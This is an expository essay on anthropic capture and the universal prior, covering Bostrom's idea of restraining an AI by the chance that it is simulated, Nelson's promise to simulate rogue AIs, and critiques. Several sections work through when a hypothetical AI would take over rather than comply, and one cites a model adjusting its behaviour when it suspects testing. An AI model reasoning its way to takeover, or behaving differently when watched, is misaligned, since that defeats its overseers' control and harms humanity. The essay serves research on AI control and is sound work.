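# Anthropic Capture: When a Reasoner Using the Universal Prior Concludes It Is Probably Simulated

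## The universal prior, and what it means for a reasoner to conclude it is simulated

Anthropic capture occurs when a reasoner acts or predicts as the makers of a simulation would want because it thinks it may be inside that simulation. Much of the argument concerns an ideal predictor that mathematicians can define but nobody can build. An exact formula determines its beliefs, so we can at least try to work out what they would be.

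A hypothetical machine receives video from a camera overlooking a courtyard, encoded as bits, and its only job is to predict the next bits. It considers every possible computer program, keeps those whose output begins with exactly the bits recorded so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Some of the remaining programs contain physical laws, a starting state, and an instruction for reading off the light that falls on the camera. Others run a different universe, in which life evolves and the inhabitants build computers and use one to simulate a courtyard with a camera in it. Both kinds of program have produced the same output so far. If the second kind carries most of the weight, the machine's forecast for the next frame is mostly a forecast of what those inhabitants will do with their simulation.

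### The universal prior

The rule for how much to trust each program comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed it in the 1960s. Take a universal machine U, one that can run any program written for any other computer, and feed it coin flips in place of a program. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, of a string of data x is the chance that the output then begins with x. Any particular program of ℓ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the chance is a sum, which *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) writes as

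$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the star stands for "followed by anything". In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) the sum runs over minimal programs only, meaning those that would no longer produce x if one cut off their last bit. Without that restriction one would count the same program again with every possible tail of junk.

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* assumes that coin flips generate a code, which then produces the data. If coin flips generated the data directly, there would be nothing to learn from the data. Random codes often produce patterned data, because a short code with a loop in it is relatively likely to come up by chance. Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, follows mathematically from this assumption.

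After the data $x$, the universal prior $M$ assigns probability $M(xb)/M(x)$ to the next bit being $b$. This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which eliminates programs whose output contradicts the data and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

Suppose that only two programs fit the camera's record, one 10 bits long and the other 13. (Infinitely many would really fit, but two are enough for this example.) Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so the shorter program has 8/9 of the total weight and the longer has 1/9. If the shorter program outputs 0 next and the longer outputs 1, the machine gives 0 a probability of 8/9. If a 1 then arrives, the shorter program is ruled out and the longer one has all the weight. If instead both programs output 0 and a 0 arrives, the shares stay at 8/9 and 1/9, as they would after any amount of data that both programs predict correctly.

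Theorists put up with the oddities of this predictor because it learns so well. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* states the inequality behind the main guarantee. For any machine T that generates data by a computable process, perhaps with some randomness,

$$M(y)\ \ge\ 2^{-\ell(T)}\,P_T(y)$$

where ℓ(T) is the length of T's description and $P_T(y)$ is the probability that T produces data beginning with y. Take logarithms, and the universal predictor's total surprise at the data, in bits, exceeds the surprise of someone who knew T all along by at most ℓ(T). If the true description of the courtyard takes 1,000 bits, the machine loses at most 1,000 bits over its whole life, however long that is. The bound leaves open when the errors come and what they cost. It also covers predictions only. It does not promise that the machine will find the true program among others that print the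 same frames.

The choice of U matters for the same reason. Rewriting a program in another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator, and with enough data the predictions of two universal predictors that use different languages converge. But when two programs always give the same output, the language determines the ratio of their weights, and no amount of data changes it. The three-bit lead in the small example could easily vanish or reverse in another reasonable language.

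The universal prior weights each program only by its length, ignoring running time and memory. A 500-bit program that prints the frames at once therefore gets the same weight as a 500-bit program that first computes billions of years of some other world's history. This is why programs containing simulators can get significant weight. Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a lawful universe can take very few bits to specify. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule about their neighbours, and he thinks agents with preferences would quite likely appear somewhere in such a universe. They might take an absurdly long time to appear, but the delay would not reduce the program's weight.

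No one can compute M(x) either. The obvious method is to run all programs side by side and add each one's weight to a total once its output begins with x. The total rises toward M(x), but a short program that has printed nothing for a very long time may still print x and add a lot. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the total gets arbitrarily close to the correct value, but we never know how close it is. The ratio needed for prediction is even harder to approximate, because the totals for its numerator and denominator both keep rising. A real machine could therefore only approximate these beliefs, and its approximation might treat simulators quite differently from the ideal.

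Marcus Hutter turned the predictor into an agent, AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI as working in cycles: it outputs an action, then receives an input made up of an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be producing those inputs in response to its actions, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards. AIXI is uncomputable because the prior is, and Hutter's later summary, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), presents it more as a formal definition of intelligence than as an algorithm. AIXI has no goals stored separately from its inputs. Since the reward is part of the input, a program that explains AIXI's experience must output the rewards too. Hutter designed it this way because he expected humans to eventually be the environment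 and to want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, but in a program where simulators supply the inputs, the simulators have that power.

### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

"I am in a simulation" can be a claim about what the world is like or about which part of it one occupies. Philosophers treat beliefs of the second kind separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) defines them as beliefs about one's position in the world, as opposed to beliefs about how the world is in itself. One of its examples is John Perry's amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. He can read his own biography and a full account of the building and still not know that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five. David Lewis gave a more extreme example, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest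 mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is.

Someone who believes that the world contains both original people and perfect simulations of them is in much the same position as the gods. Nick Bostrom built an argument on this in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He assumes that a computer could host experiences like ours. Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive long enough to run vast numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, let $f_I$ be the fraction of those that care to, and let N be the average number of simulations that each interested civilisation runs. If simulated and original histories hold about equally many people, the simulated share of everyone with experiences like ours is

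$$f_{sim}=\frac{f_P\,f_I\,N}{f_P\,f_I\,N+1}$$

If both fractions are one in a thousand and N is a billion, the share is 1000/1001, or 99.9%. A principle of indifference then applies this share to oneself. If a certain share of the people in your position are simulated, and nothing you know bears on whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should equal that share. Bostrom concludes only that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation becomes able to run such simulations, almost none of those that can will choose to, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

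Bostrom's argument depends on how many people are simulated, while a universal predictor weights explanations by program length in bits. A program that runs a universe also needs a pointer, which specifies where in that universe to read the data and adds to the program's length. (UDASSA, a rule for self-locating belief, similarly weights every observer-moment by the length of the shortest description that picks it out.) Two rival explanations can therefore involve exactly the same universe and differ only in where the data come from. For example, one program points at the camera in the courtyard, while another runs the universe for ten thousand years more and points at a computer on which historians are simulating the courtyard.

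### How a predictor "concludes" that it is simulated

The universal predictor contains weighted programs, with no explicit belief about whether it is simulated. An observer who could read the programs would have to sort them into simulated explanations, which run a universe whose inhabitants simulate the reasoner, and unsimulated explanations, in which the reasoner arose without anyone simulating it. A few programs would fit neither category, such as one that stores the frames in compressed form and prints them without running any universe. Saying that the predictor "concludes" it is simulated is shorthand for saying that most of its posterior weight, the weight after updating on the data, lies on simulated explanations.

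That shorthand can mislead, because the majority has no special role in the mathematics. Write s for the share of weight on simulated explanations. The forecast for an event b is then

$$P(b)=s\,P_{sim}(b)+(1-s)\,P_{rest}(b)$$

and it departs from what the other programs alone would forecast by $s\,(P_{sim}(b)-P_{rest}(b))$. Let s be 0.99 and let every program foresee the same quiet courtyard tomorrow. The difference is zero, and the machine predicts just as it would if it had never considered simulators. Now let s be only 0.2, and let the simulators in those programs plan to turn the sky green at noon. The forecast of a green sky rises from about nothing to 20%, although the machine has "concluded" nothing of the kind. What counts is the weight multiplied by the disagreement.

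Disagreement has to come from an intervention, a change the simulators make so that the simulation departs from what its physics would have produced. According to Xu, beings who want us to act in certain ways have a reason to alter their simulation to change our predictions, and to be selective about when they do so. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a hypothetical universe, Adversaria, whose inhabitants simulate simple universes from the viewpoint of important decision makers and intervene right after the important decisions. The people of another universe, Predictoria, worry that they may be in one of these simulations, and some might change their actions for fear of punishment. Adversaria could also influence them more subtly, by shifting the probabilities they assign to what follows a pivotal moment, a decision important enough that simulators would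 want to affect it.

A reasoner that thinks in words can reach the same conclusion without summing over programs. In Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, the narrator faces a pivotal decision and reflects that such moments are rare in base reality, while a civilisation that chose to simulate them could produce millions. He concludes that he is probably simulated, and probably in a simulation that saves compute by containing only him and his observations. He remembers no visible interference, but the simulators could still interfere after he decides. Their motive would be to make someone like him in base reality, reasoning the same way, believe himself simulated and let them shape his predictions. The narrator calls this "classic anthropic capture".

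### From belief to capture

Anthropic capture occurs when a reasoner changes its behaviour because it believes it may be in a simulation whose makers respond to what it does. For a pure predictor, the behaviour is its predictions. Bostrom used the phrase in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a way of restraining an AI through the chance that it is simulated, while Matolcsi's narrator is the target of outsiders who want influence over him. The mechanism is the same in both cases. The belief alone is harmless, because if a reasoner is certain that it lives in a simulation which nobody watches or touches, its belief gives it no reason to act differently.

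Judging whether capture would happen takes four steps, illustrated here with invented numbers: weigh, match, update and act. The first step is to compare the lengths of the two kinds of explanation. If the best simulated explanation of the courtyard is 20 bits shorter than the best unsimulated one, the odds in favour of being simulated are $2^{20}$, or about a million, to one. The second is to estimate how often simulators would get the courtyard right, down to the last pixel. If they do so only one time in 1,024, the odds drop to 1,024 to one. The third is to account for the absence of any visible intervention so far. If three quarters of the faithful simulations would have shown one by now, the odds drop to 256 to one. The last step is to decide how to act on those odds.

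Even if the machine concludes that it is probably simulated, it still has to decide what to do. That depends on what the simulators want, whether they would really respond, and whether giving in is a good policy for a reasoner in its position. The conclusion itself depends on the assumed length of the simulated explanation. If that explanation were 20 bits longer instead of 20 bits shorter, with everything else unchanged, the odds would be about four billion to one against the machine being simulated.

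## Bostrom's proposal to restrain an AI by the chance that it is simulated

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses anthropic capture in a two-page box, in a chapter on how a project might keep control of an AI far more capable than its builders. The chapter divides the possible methods into motivation selection, which shapes the AI's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Bostrom describes four kinds of capability control. Boxing cuts the AI off from the outside world, incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals, stunting limits its faculties or information, and tripwires test it and shut it down at signs of danger.

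The box comes at the end of the part on incentives. The EA Forum wiki entry *Capability control method* accordingly classes anthropic capture as an incentive method, while *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, lists it separately. The first classification explains more. Incentives normally need a balance of power. A charitable foundation obeys the law because a court can fine it or close it, but no court could do that to an AI with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world. Even that AI could not overpower whoever runs the computer simulating its world. If it thinks such people may exist, rewards and penalties still matter to it.

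### What the AI must believe, and what it must want

The method works only if the AI assigns substantial probability to living in a simulation. Bostrom points out that many AIs already inhabit simulated worlds, made of line drawings, text or chess positions, and he expects much richer ones. His simulation argument then applies to AIs as well as to people, and he thinks the youngest superintelligences have the most reason to worry that they are simulated. One that has not yet spread beyond its home planet uses a small fraction of one planet's resources, so a civilisation that had spread through space could simulate it a great many times with very little of its own resources. If a non-trivial fraction of such civilisations did this, a young superintelligence should take the possibility seriously without anyone having to deceive it.

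The AI also needs a view about what the simulators want. It must expect that, in most of the simulated worlds that match its observations, it will be rewarded for cooperating and not for trying to escape its box or acting against its creators. Bostrom states this as a condition and gives no argument that it holds. This leaves a large gap, because an AI could be almost certain that it is simulated and still have no idea what its simulators want.

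Even if the AI holds both beliefs, the effect depends on its final goal. Bostrom first considers a goal that no amount of resources would satisfy, such as making as many paperclips as possible, where twice as many is twice as good. An AI with this goal probably can't affect the number of paperclips much if it is simulated, but it might turn a planet into paperclips if it isn't. It therefore chooses its actions mainly by how well they would work in the real world, and may act as though it were certain that it is not simulated, even while it thinks that it probably is.

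His other example is an AI with a goal that takes few resources to meet, such as getting forty-five virtual paperclips. Simulators could provide those as easily as anyone in the real world. Much of the value this AI can expect may lie in simulated worlds, so it has reason to consider what simulators would reward. It might leave humanity alone even though it could take over and doing so would in fact have served its goal slightly better.

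The contrast depends on there being more to gain in unsimulated reality than in a simulation. Bostrom argues that there is, because any computation inside a simulation also runs on the computer outside it, so the outer world must have at least as much computing power. He admits in an endnote that this doesn't strictly prove the point, because universes that contain simulations might have so many more resources than other universes that the average simulated civilisation has more than the average unsimulated one.

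### When compliance pays

The argument about goals reduces to one inequality. Let p be the AI's credence that it is simulated. If it is, complying earns it R and defying earns nothing. If it isn't, defying earns G and complying earns a smaller amount g. Compliance has the higher expected value when

$$pR+(1-p)\,g\;>\;(1-p)\,G,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad pR>(1-p)(G-g).$$

Write L for the loss G − g, which is what the AI gives up by complying in the real world. Solving for p gives

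$$p>\frac{L}{R+L}.$$

Suppose an AI's utility cannot go above 1, and simulators would give it the full amount for complying, so R = 1. In the real world, its human operators treat it well, so complying gets it 0.9, while taking over would get it 1, so L = 0.1. This AI complies if it thinks the chance that it is simulated is greater than 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

Suppose an AI values every paperclip equally. It could make a million by taking over and would get one by complying, and simulators would also give it one for complying. Here R = 1 and L = 999,999, so p must exceed 0.999999 for the AI to comply. Even if it is 99% sure that it is simulated, it takes over. It would probably lose one paperclip by doing so, but it has a 1% chance of gaining 999,999, which is worth about 10,000 on average. Two AIs that both put the chance of being simulated at 50% could therefore act differently, one complying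 and the other taking over, if their values of R and L differ.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to R, so a large enough reward could in principle restrain the second AI too. If the simulators could credibly offer it ten million paperclips for good behaviour, its threshold would fall back to about 1/11. Bostrom's assumption that simulations are poor in resources rules this out, so his endnote is more important than its position suggests.

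Capping the AI's utility is not enough. If the operators give a capped AI nothing for cooperating in the real world, then L = 1, and the AI needs a credence above one half that it is simulated before it will cooperate. To keep that threshold low, the operators must already be running a decent incentive scheme. Just before the box, Bostrom describes one, crediting the idea to Carl Shulman. It rewards the AI with "cryptographic reward tokens", secret number sequences that the AI has been built to value and that the operators can quickly destroy if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second 99% of what remains, and so on. Bostrom says that such an AI will cooperate if defecting carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than a 1% risk. If losing that token means losing everything, this holds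 by a narrow margin, because cooperating is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and defecting is worth at most 0.98.

Bostrom worries that the AI might not trust people to deliver the reward. They could change their minds, raise their requirements or become incapacitated, and those risks might be greater than the risk of seizing the tokens by force. A chance that the AI is simulated would help by making seizure riskier, since simulators could notice and withhold the reward.

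Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, makes the same point about goals using a utility function that keeps rising with the number of paperclips but approaches an upper bound. A simple example is n/(n+1) for n paperclips, which makes nine paperclips worth 0.9 and a million worth 0.999999. If complying brings nine paperclips, whether or not the AI is simulated, and taking over brings a million, the threshold is about 10%. For an AI with linear utility, the same offer gives a threshold of 99.9991%. The bounded AI always prefers more paperclips, so it never becomes indifferent to taking over, but it has very little to gain from it.

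Casper considers an AI's belief that it may be simulated as a weakness that designers could install on purpose. He uses "Achilles heel" to mean a lasting decision-theoretic delusion that designers can implant in a system, and that makes it fail in unusual situations but does little harm in ordinary ones. For an AI, believing in simulators would be like believing it had an off-switch that it could not stop anyone from pressing. His example is a superintelligence whose goal is to make humans happy, and which might forcibly stimulate their brains to do so. If it thought that human simulators would turn it off for that, it would have a reason to look for methods without coercion or deceit.

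He also suggests how a system might come to believe this. An early AI that compares itself with other AIs would expect most of them to be simulated if it thought that nobody would build one for real without simulating some first, or that people would later simulate many early AIs. It might work this out alone, or its makers could encourage the belief, for instance by giving it reasons for testing AIs in simulation before building them. Some of this encouragement would be honest and some could be deceptive, which matters if the AI later checks what it was told. Casper doesn't expect the belief to be entirely stable, since an AI that never sees simulators intervene might gradually stop believing in them.

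### Nelson's promise to simulate a hostile AI

Someone who wants the AI to believe that simulators reward cooperation could try to make that belief true. Rolf Nelson (2007) set out a plan for this in *Adam Elga on deterrence* and earlier blog posts, seven years before Bostrom's book. In the simplest version, which he also posted to the SL4 mailing list, a rogue AI appears in 2040 whose goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. It is about to convert the Earth into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect.

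A person in 2007 can do nothing to make that AI less likely, but can make a public promise. If a friendly AI arrives instead, the person will ask it to run a copy of the rogue AI, with the goals and observations the rogue would have had, up to the point where the copy decides whether to destroy mankind. If the copy goes ahead, the person will have it shut down before it can finish its calculation. If it finds a harmless way to calculate, it may finish. The rogue AI of 2040 has read the whole internet, so it knows about the promise and can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Its goal is also satiable in Bostrom's sense, since calculating four hundred decimal places in a simulation satisfies it as well as calculating them anywhere else.

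Nelson tried to work out the details of the proposal for a version of AIXI that considers only programs of limited length and running time and receives a reward of 0 or 1 in each cycle. In the scenario, Alice and Bob both offer to build a friendly AI. Alice would succeed and Bob would build AIXI by mistake, but nobody knows which of them is competent, and a coin toss decides who gets to try. Before the toss, Alice announces that if she wins, her friendly AI will build its own AIXI and give it exactly the inputs that Bob's would have received if he had won. The friendly AI will cut off all reward unless this AIXI leaves people a reasonable amount of autonomy.

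AIXI gets the same inputs either way, so it forms the same beliefs and takes the same action. It has two good explanations of its experience, "Alice won" and "Bob won". They describe the same world except for the result of the toss, and that difference makes neither explanation longer. The two programs differ in their pointers, since one might have to find the first powerful AI ever built and the other the second.

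Nelson sets the value of an unrestrained takeover at 1 and that of a takeover that spares people's freedom at 0.999. AIXI then spares their freedom if its credence in "Alice won" is above 0.001, which matches the threshold formula with R = 0.999 and L = 0.001. The program for the "Alice won" explanation can therefore be about 10 bits longer than its rival. That seems a comfortable margin for a description that says "second" where the other says "first", but the true difference depends on how programs pick out an AI's input channels, and Nelson only gives examples of how they might.

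Alice's friendly AI would also have to be simple enough for AIXI to predict, because this version of AIXI assigns a reward of zero forever to any scenario it cannot compute. If AIXI could not predict the friendly AI, it would assign zero reward to the world in which Alice won and ignore her offer. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead, zero would be the best possible score, and AIXI would seek out scenarios it could not compute.

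Nelson thought the plan would probably fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations. It might reason badly and reject the idea. Its programmers might have built in an axiom that its world is real, or it might have evolved such an axiom because acting on it was useful. It might create many simulated copies of itself. Its goals might refer explicitly to things outside any simulation, or include a rule never to give in to rewards and punishments. Given the stakes, he still thought the chance of success was high enough to justify trying.

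The title of Nelson's post refers to a human version of the problem. In a 2004 paper, the philosopher Adam Elga considered whether Dr Evil should be deterred by people who may have made a duplicate of him. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil should be, though he was "not entirely comfortable" with the conclusion. Nelson guessed that Elga, if honest, would say he wouldn't give in. He granted that neither he nor his readers would accept the argument if someone tried it on them, but he hoped an AI might reason differently.

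Nelson later proposed a vaguer promise, in case people in 2007 thought of the wrong threat. Once a friendly AI existed, they would ask it which promise would have been best to make, and then keep that one. The promise could use no more than about 0.00001 of humanity's resources at that time, and would have to improve humanity's prospects by at least as large a factor, for example by cutting a 50% risk of destruction to just under 49.9995%. *Message to Any Future AI* builds on Nelson's plan and addresses the AI directly, as an "Easter egg" for it to find. It argues that the AI is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, that tests whether it is benevolent to humans.

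Even with all its resources, a future civilisation could not simulate every possible rogue AI, because their goals could vary too much. One might want digits of pi, another large primes, and a third some obscure constant. Simulators could instead draw a random sample. Each possible AI would then have to estimate its chance of being drawn, which, for a given number of simulations, shrinks as the number of possible goals grows.

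### A game in which the uncertainty does produce cooperation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a model in which every step can be checked. Two AI agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma once. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 if it defects while the other cooperates.

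If the agents first get a device that simulates their own encounter and shows them the result before they choose, they still defect. Agents watching a simulation know that they are real, so they know that nobody will react to what they do.

Suppose the simulated agents have the same device, as do the agents they simulate, and so on down. At every level, the device has a 1% chance of failing to run, so the chain eventually ends. Each agent sees the results of all the simulations nested below its own level, then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Only the choices of the real pair, at the top, determine payoffs. The agents can follow a rule called grim trigger, which is to cooperate if the opponent cooperated in every simulation they see, and otherwise defect.

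An agent that has seen only cooperation must decide whether to defect. There are on average 99 simulated encounters for each real one, and among agents who see any given number of simulations, one in a hundred is real. If this agent is real, defecting gains it 2. If it is simulated, the opponent one level up will see the defection and defect too, and this repeats at each level up to the real pair, whose payoff drops from 3 to 1. In the terms used above, R and L are both 2, so the threshold is one half. Since p = 0.99 exceeds it, the agent cooperates.

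Kovarik and colleagues prove that the set-up is strategically equivalent to playing the original game over and over, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Known results about repeated games therefore carry over, including some unwelcome ones. For example, the agents can settle into unfair arrangements. One agent might use grim trigger to demand that the other accept being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

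The proof assumes that the simulations are faithful copies which the agents cannot tell from reality, and the paper acknowledges that this can be problematic. It also assumes that the agents are rational, without predicting that real AI systems will be. Its simulated agents gain nothing for themselves and cooperate because their choice affects the real payoff, while Bostrom's AI cooperates because it hopes for a reward inside the simulation. An AI that cared only about real paperclips could take part in this game, provided that a real counterpart would act on what the simulation showed. The agents also know that the device exists and what it does, and are unsure only of their level. Bostrom's AI would have to guess whether it has simulators and what they want.

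### Recent proposals, and the reply that an AI would see through them

Proposals aimed at current AI systems have revived the idea. *The Simulation Gambit*, an online essay, argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI will conclude by itself that cooperation is the best strategy. According to the essay, any civilisation able to deploy a superintelligence would first test many in simulation and delete the ones that defect, so a superintelligence should suspect that it is in such a test. The essay adds that the argument is stronger with several AIs, because an AI plotting with another can't rule out that its partner is a honeypot, a decoy planted by the simulators.

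The essay's payoff table gives +10 for cooperating with a cooperator, −5 for cooperating with a defector, +15 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 when both defect. Defecting is therefore better by 5 whether the other party cooperates or defects. Cooperation is the better choice only because the table assigns minus infinity to defecting against a honeypot, which makes any chance of a honeypot sufficient, however small. But an equally small chance of simulators who infinitely punish cooperation would leave the comparison undefined. If the payoff for defecting against a honeypot is −100 instead, the AI cooperates when the chance of a honeypot is above 5/115, or about 4%. That conclusion is sensible, but much weaker than the essay's claim that any chance is enough.

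The essay reports no experiment, but it makes predictions, including that by 2027 frontier models will flag more than 15% of their own high-stakes outputs as potentially misaligned in unsupervised evaluations, and that more capable agents will defect less in multi-agent experiments. According to the essay, growing deception and power-seeking without such self-reporting would count as a refutation. The essay also acknowledges that its approach may secure only initial cooperation, since an AI that searched long enough for signs of a simulation and found none might come to doubt that there was one.

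*A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) proposes teaching AI systems a complete worldview called Simulation Theology, in which a "Higher-Level Optimizer" runs our universe to train humans for tasks in base reality. An AI that harmed humans would spoil the training, making the optimizer more likely to end the simulation and the AI with it. Habdank cites research in which people with psychopathic traits behaved much less antisocially if they held religious beliefs in inescapable monitoring and punishment. He wants an equivalent belief to restrain AI systems when no human is watching.

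Habdank's doctrine supplies simulators with a reason to protect humans, which Bostrom raised only as a possibility. But Habdank chose these simulators for their effect on the AI, and he says he does not assert the doctrine as fact. An AI able to ask why it holds the belief could find this out, and would then need an independent reason to keep it. Whether a trained model would discard the belief in practice is an empirical question. Habdank outlines protocols for testing whether the worldview reduces deception, but these are only plans, and his starting evidence concerns humans.

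The online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* replies to a cruder scheme in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* The scheme is to train an AI in a small simulated world, release it into a bigger one, and repeat this a few times, so that it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation when it reaches the real world. The supplement argues that the AI could easily tell, because reality is big enough to explain how the AI came to exist and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws are simple and consistent, unlike those of a video game with an AI added to it. The AI could also run its own tests. If it made a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, a billion trades of human intelligence might follow within a day, and although its operators could fake a billion stupid trades, they couldn't fake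 a billion intelligent ones. The supplement adds that AIs can already often tell when someone is testing them, and cites an evaluation in which GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and adjusted its approach.

This is convincing against operators who build the fake world themselves and have less computing power and intelligence than the AI they want to fool. It doesn't apply to Bostrom's simulators, who are mature superintelligences and could supply a billion intelligent traders. It also matters how sure the AI must be that it isn't simulated before it stops complying. An AI that starts at even odds and has Nelson's threshold of 0.001 needs evidence that favours reality by 999 to 1. A paperclip maximiser with a threshold of 0.999999 would never have complied.

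A footnote on the same page discusses simulators "beyond physics", and its objection is to R. Even if a superintelligence worries about them a little, If Anyone Builds It finds no particular reason to think that they care how it treats humans. They might as easily be upset if it spared us. Sparing us would also mean giving up a definite gain, the resources that humans control on the planet where the AI begins its expansion. The argument is strongest for an AI with large ambitions, because its L is large. For an AI that wants only a few reward tokens, the argument rests entirely on the claim that the simulators' wishes are unknown. Nelson's promise was meant to make those wishes known in advance. It could work only if the AI believed that the people making the promise would survive in enough possible futures and would still bother to keep it once they were safe.

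## Weighing the simulated and unsimulated explanations by description length

An AI that might obey simulators first needs to estimate the probability that it is simulated, and Bostrom's AI can only guess. A reasoner that uses the universal prior gets this probability from the lengths of the simulated and unsimulated explanations, and the result often differs from what one would expect from counting simulations.

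### Physics, starting conditions and a pointer

Xu compares four programs that predict what a person will type next. One simulates the person and their local surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third the universe from its beginning. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and outputs what the person types in that simulation.

A program that simulates only the person would be long, even though it involves the least computation. It has to contain its starting conditions, and a person at a desk would take a huge number of bits to write down. The starting conditions of the universe may take very few. A program that runs the whole universe needs a longer pointer, since it has to find one person's keystrokes in all of space and time. Xu thinks this program may still be the shortest of the four, although the pointer would probably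 be very complicated.

An explanation that runs a universe thus has three parts, and its length is

$$\ell=K(\text{physics})+K(\text{start}\mid\text{physics})+K(\text{pointer}\mid\text{physics, start})$$

where K is the length of the shortest description and the bar means "given". To get the odds of being simulated, add up the weights of all the simulated explanations that reproduce the data so far, and divide by the total for the unsimulated ones:

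$$\text{odds}=\frac{\sum_{p\ \text{simulated}}2^{-\ell(p)}}{\sum_{p\ \text{unsimulated}}2^{-\ell(p)}}$$

Programs that got any of the data wrong have already dropped out of both sums. (How hard it is for simulators to get every frame right is a separate problem.) If one program dominates each sum, the odds are just 2 to the power of the difference in length. Here is a case with invented lengths, in bits:

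| | Unsimulated | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 200 | 150 |
| Starting conditions | 100 | 90 |
| Pointer | 400 | 450 |
| Total | 700 | 690 |

The simulated explanation is 10 bits shorter, so the reasoner puts the odds that it is simulated at $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1, which is a probability of about 99.9%. The physics and starting conditions in the simulated explanation are those of the simulators' universe. Our own physics doesn't need a separate line because the simulators' computer contains it, and the pointer includes the information needed to pick our world out from everything else they simulate.

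Both explanations have tiny weights, below $2^{-689}$, but only the ratio of those weights affects the odds. Together, many longer explanations can also match the weight of a shorter one. If there were 1,024 simulated explanations, each 10 bits longer than the only unsimulated one, the odds would be even.

Running a simple universe whose inhabitants simulate ours might take a shorter program than running ours directly. Xu illustrates how this could happen with a made-up programming language, python^10, in which one must type every letter of code ten times, except inside quotation marks. Printing "Hello, world!" directly takes 67 characters. But the exec command runs any text in quotation marks as ordinary Python, and using it takes only 66. The difference would be much larger for a long program, where each extra letter takes one character instead of ten.

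The division into three parts is an assumption. A program could use the same bits twice, for example by reading its own description of the physics as a coordinate, and nobody has shown that the shortest programs keep the parts separate. Without this assumption, though, it is hard to compare the lengths at all.

### When extra copies add weight

In Bostrom's argument, if there are a billion simulated histories for every original one, the odds of being simulated are a billion to one. The universal prior weights explanations by description length rather than by the number of histories. Adding a simulation to a universe doesn't change the length of the description of its physics and starting conditions. It only adds another location that a pointer could specify.

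Suppose that finding the original courtyard takes c bits, and that finding a computer with N simulations of the courtyard also takes c bits. The simulations are numbered, and a program must say which one it reads. That takes another $\log_2 N$ bits, so the weight of each simulation is

$$2^{-(c+\log_2 N)}=\frac{2^{-c}}{N}$$

The $N$ simulated copies together have weight $2^{-c}$, the same as the original. The odds are even whether the computer runs one simulation or a trillion, because each copy's weight is inversely proportional to the number of copies.

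Now suppose instead that specifying each simulation takes c bits, the same as specifying the original. Their total weight is then $N\cdot 2^{-c}$ and the odds are N to 1 in favor of being simulated, as in Bostrom's count. Since $\log_2 10^{12}$ is about 39.9, a trillion such simulations have about the same total weight as a single explanation that is 40 bits shorter.

Whether a trillion things can all have cheap pointers depends on how many short pointers there are. A machine must be able to tell where a pointer ends, so no pointer may be the beginning of another. Mathematicians call such a code prefix-free. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form one. If you keep flipping a coin, the chance that the results begin with a given codeword of ℓ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, and they can't begin with two different codewords at once. The chances therefore can't add up to more than 1. For these four they are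 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which leaves no room for a fifth. For the pointers in any one universe, likewise,

$$\sum_{\text{pointers}}2^{-\text{length}}\le 1$$

At most two things in a universe can have one-bit pointers, and a trillion things with pointers of equal length need at least 40 bits each. This limit isn't very strict for a courtyard whose pointer takes 400 bits, because a trillion simulations with pointers of that length would take up only about $2^{-360}$ of the universe's pointer weight.

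What matters, then, is the share of a universe's pointer weight that lands on matching data. Imagine picking a pointer by flipping coins. Let $q_{sim}(w)$ be the chance that in universe w it lands on a simulated record that matches the reasoner's data, and $q_{un}(w)$ the chance that it lands on an unsimulated one. If the physics and starting conditions of w take ℓ(w) bits, the odds become

$$\text{odds}=\frac{\sum_w 2^{-\ell(w)}\,q_{sim}(w)}{\sum_w 2^{-\ell(w)}\,q_{un}(w)}$$

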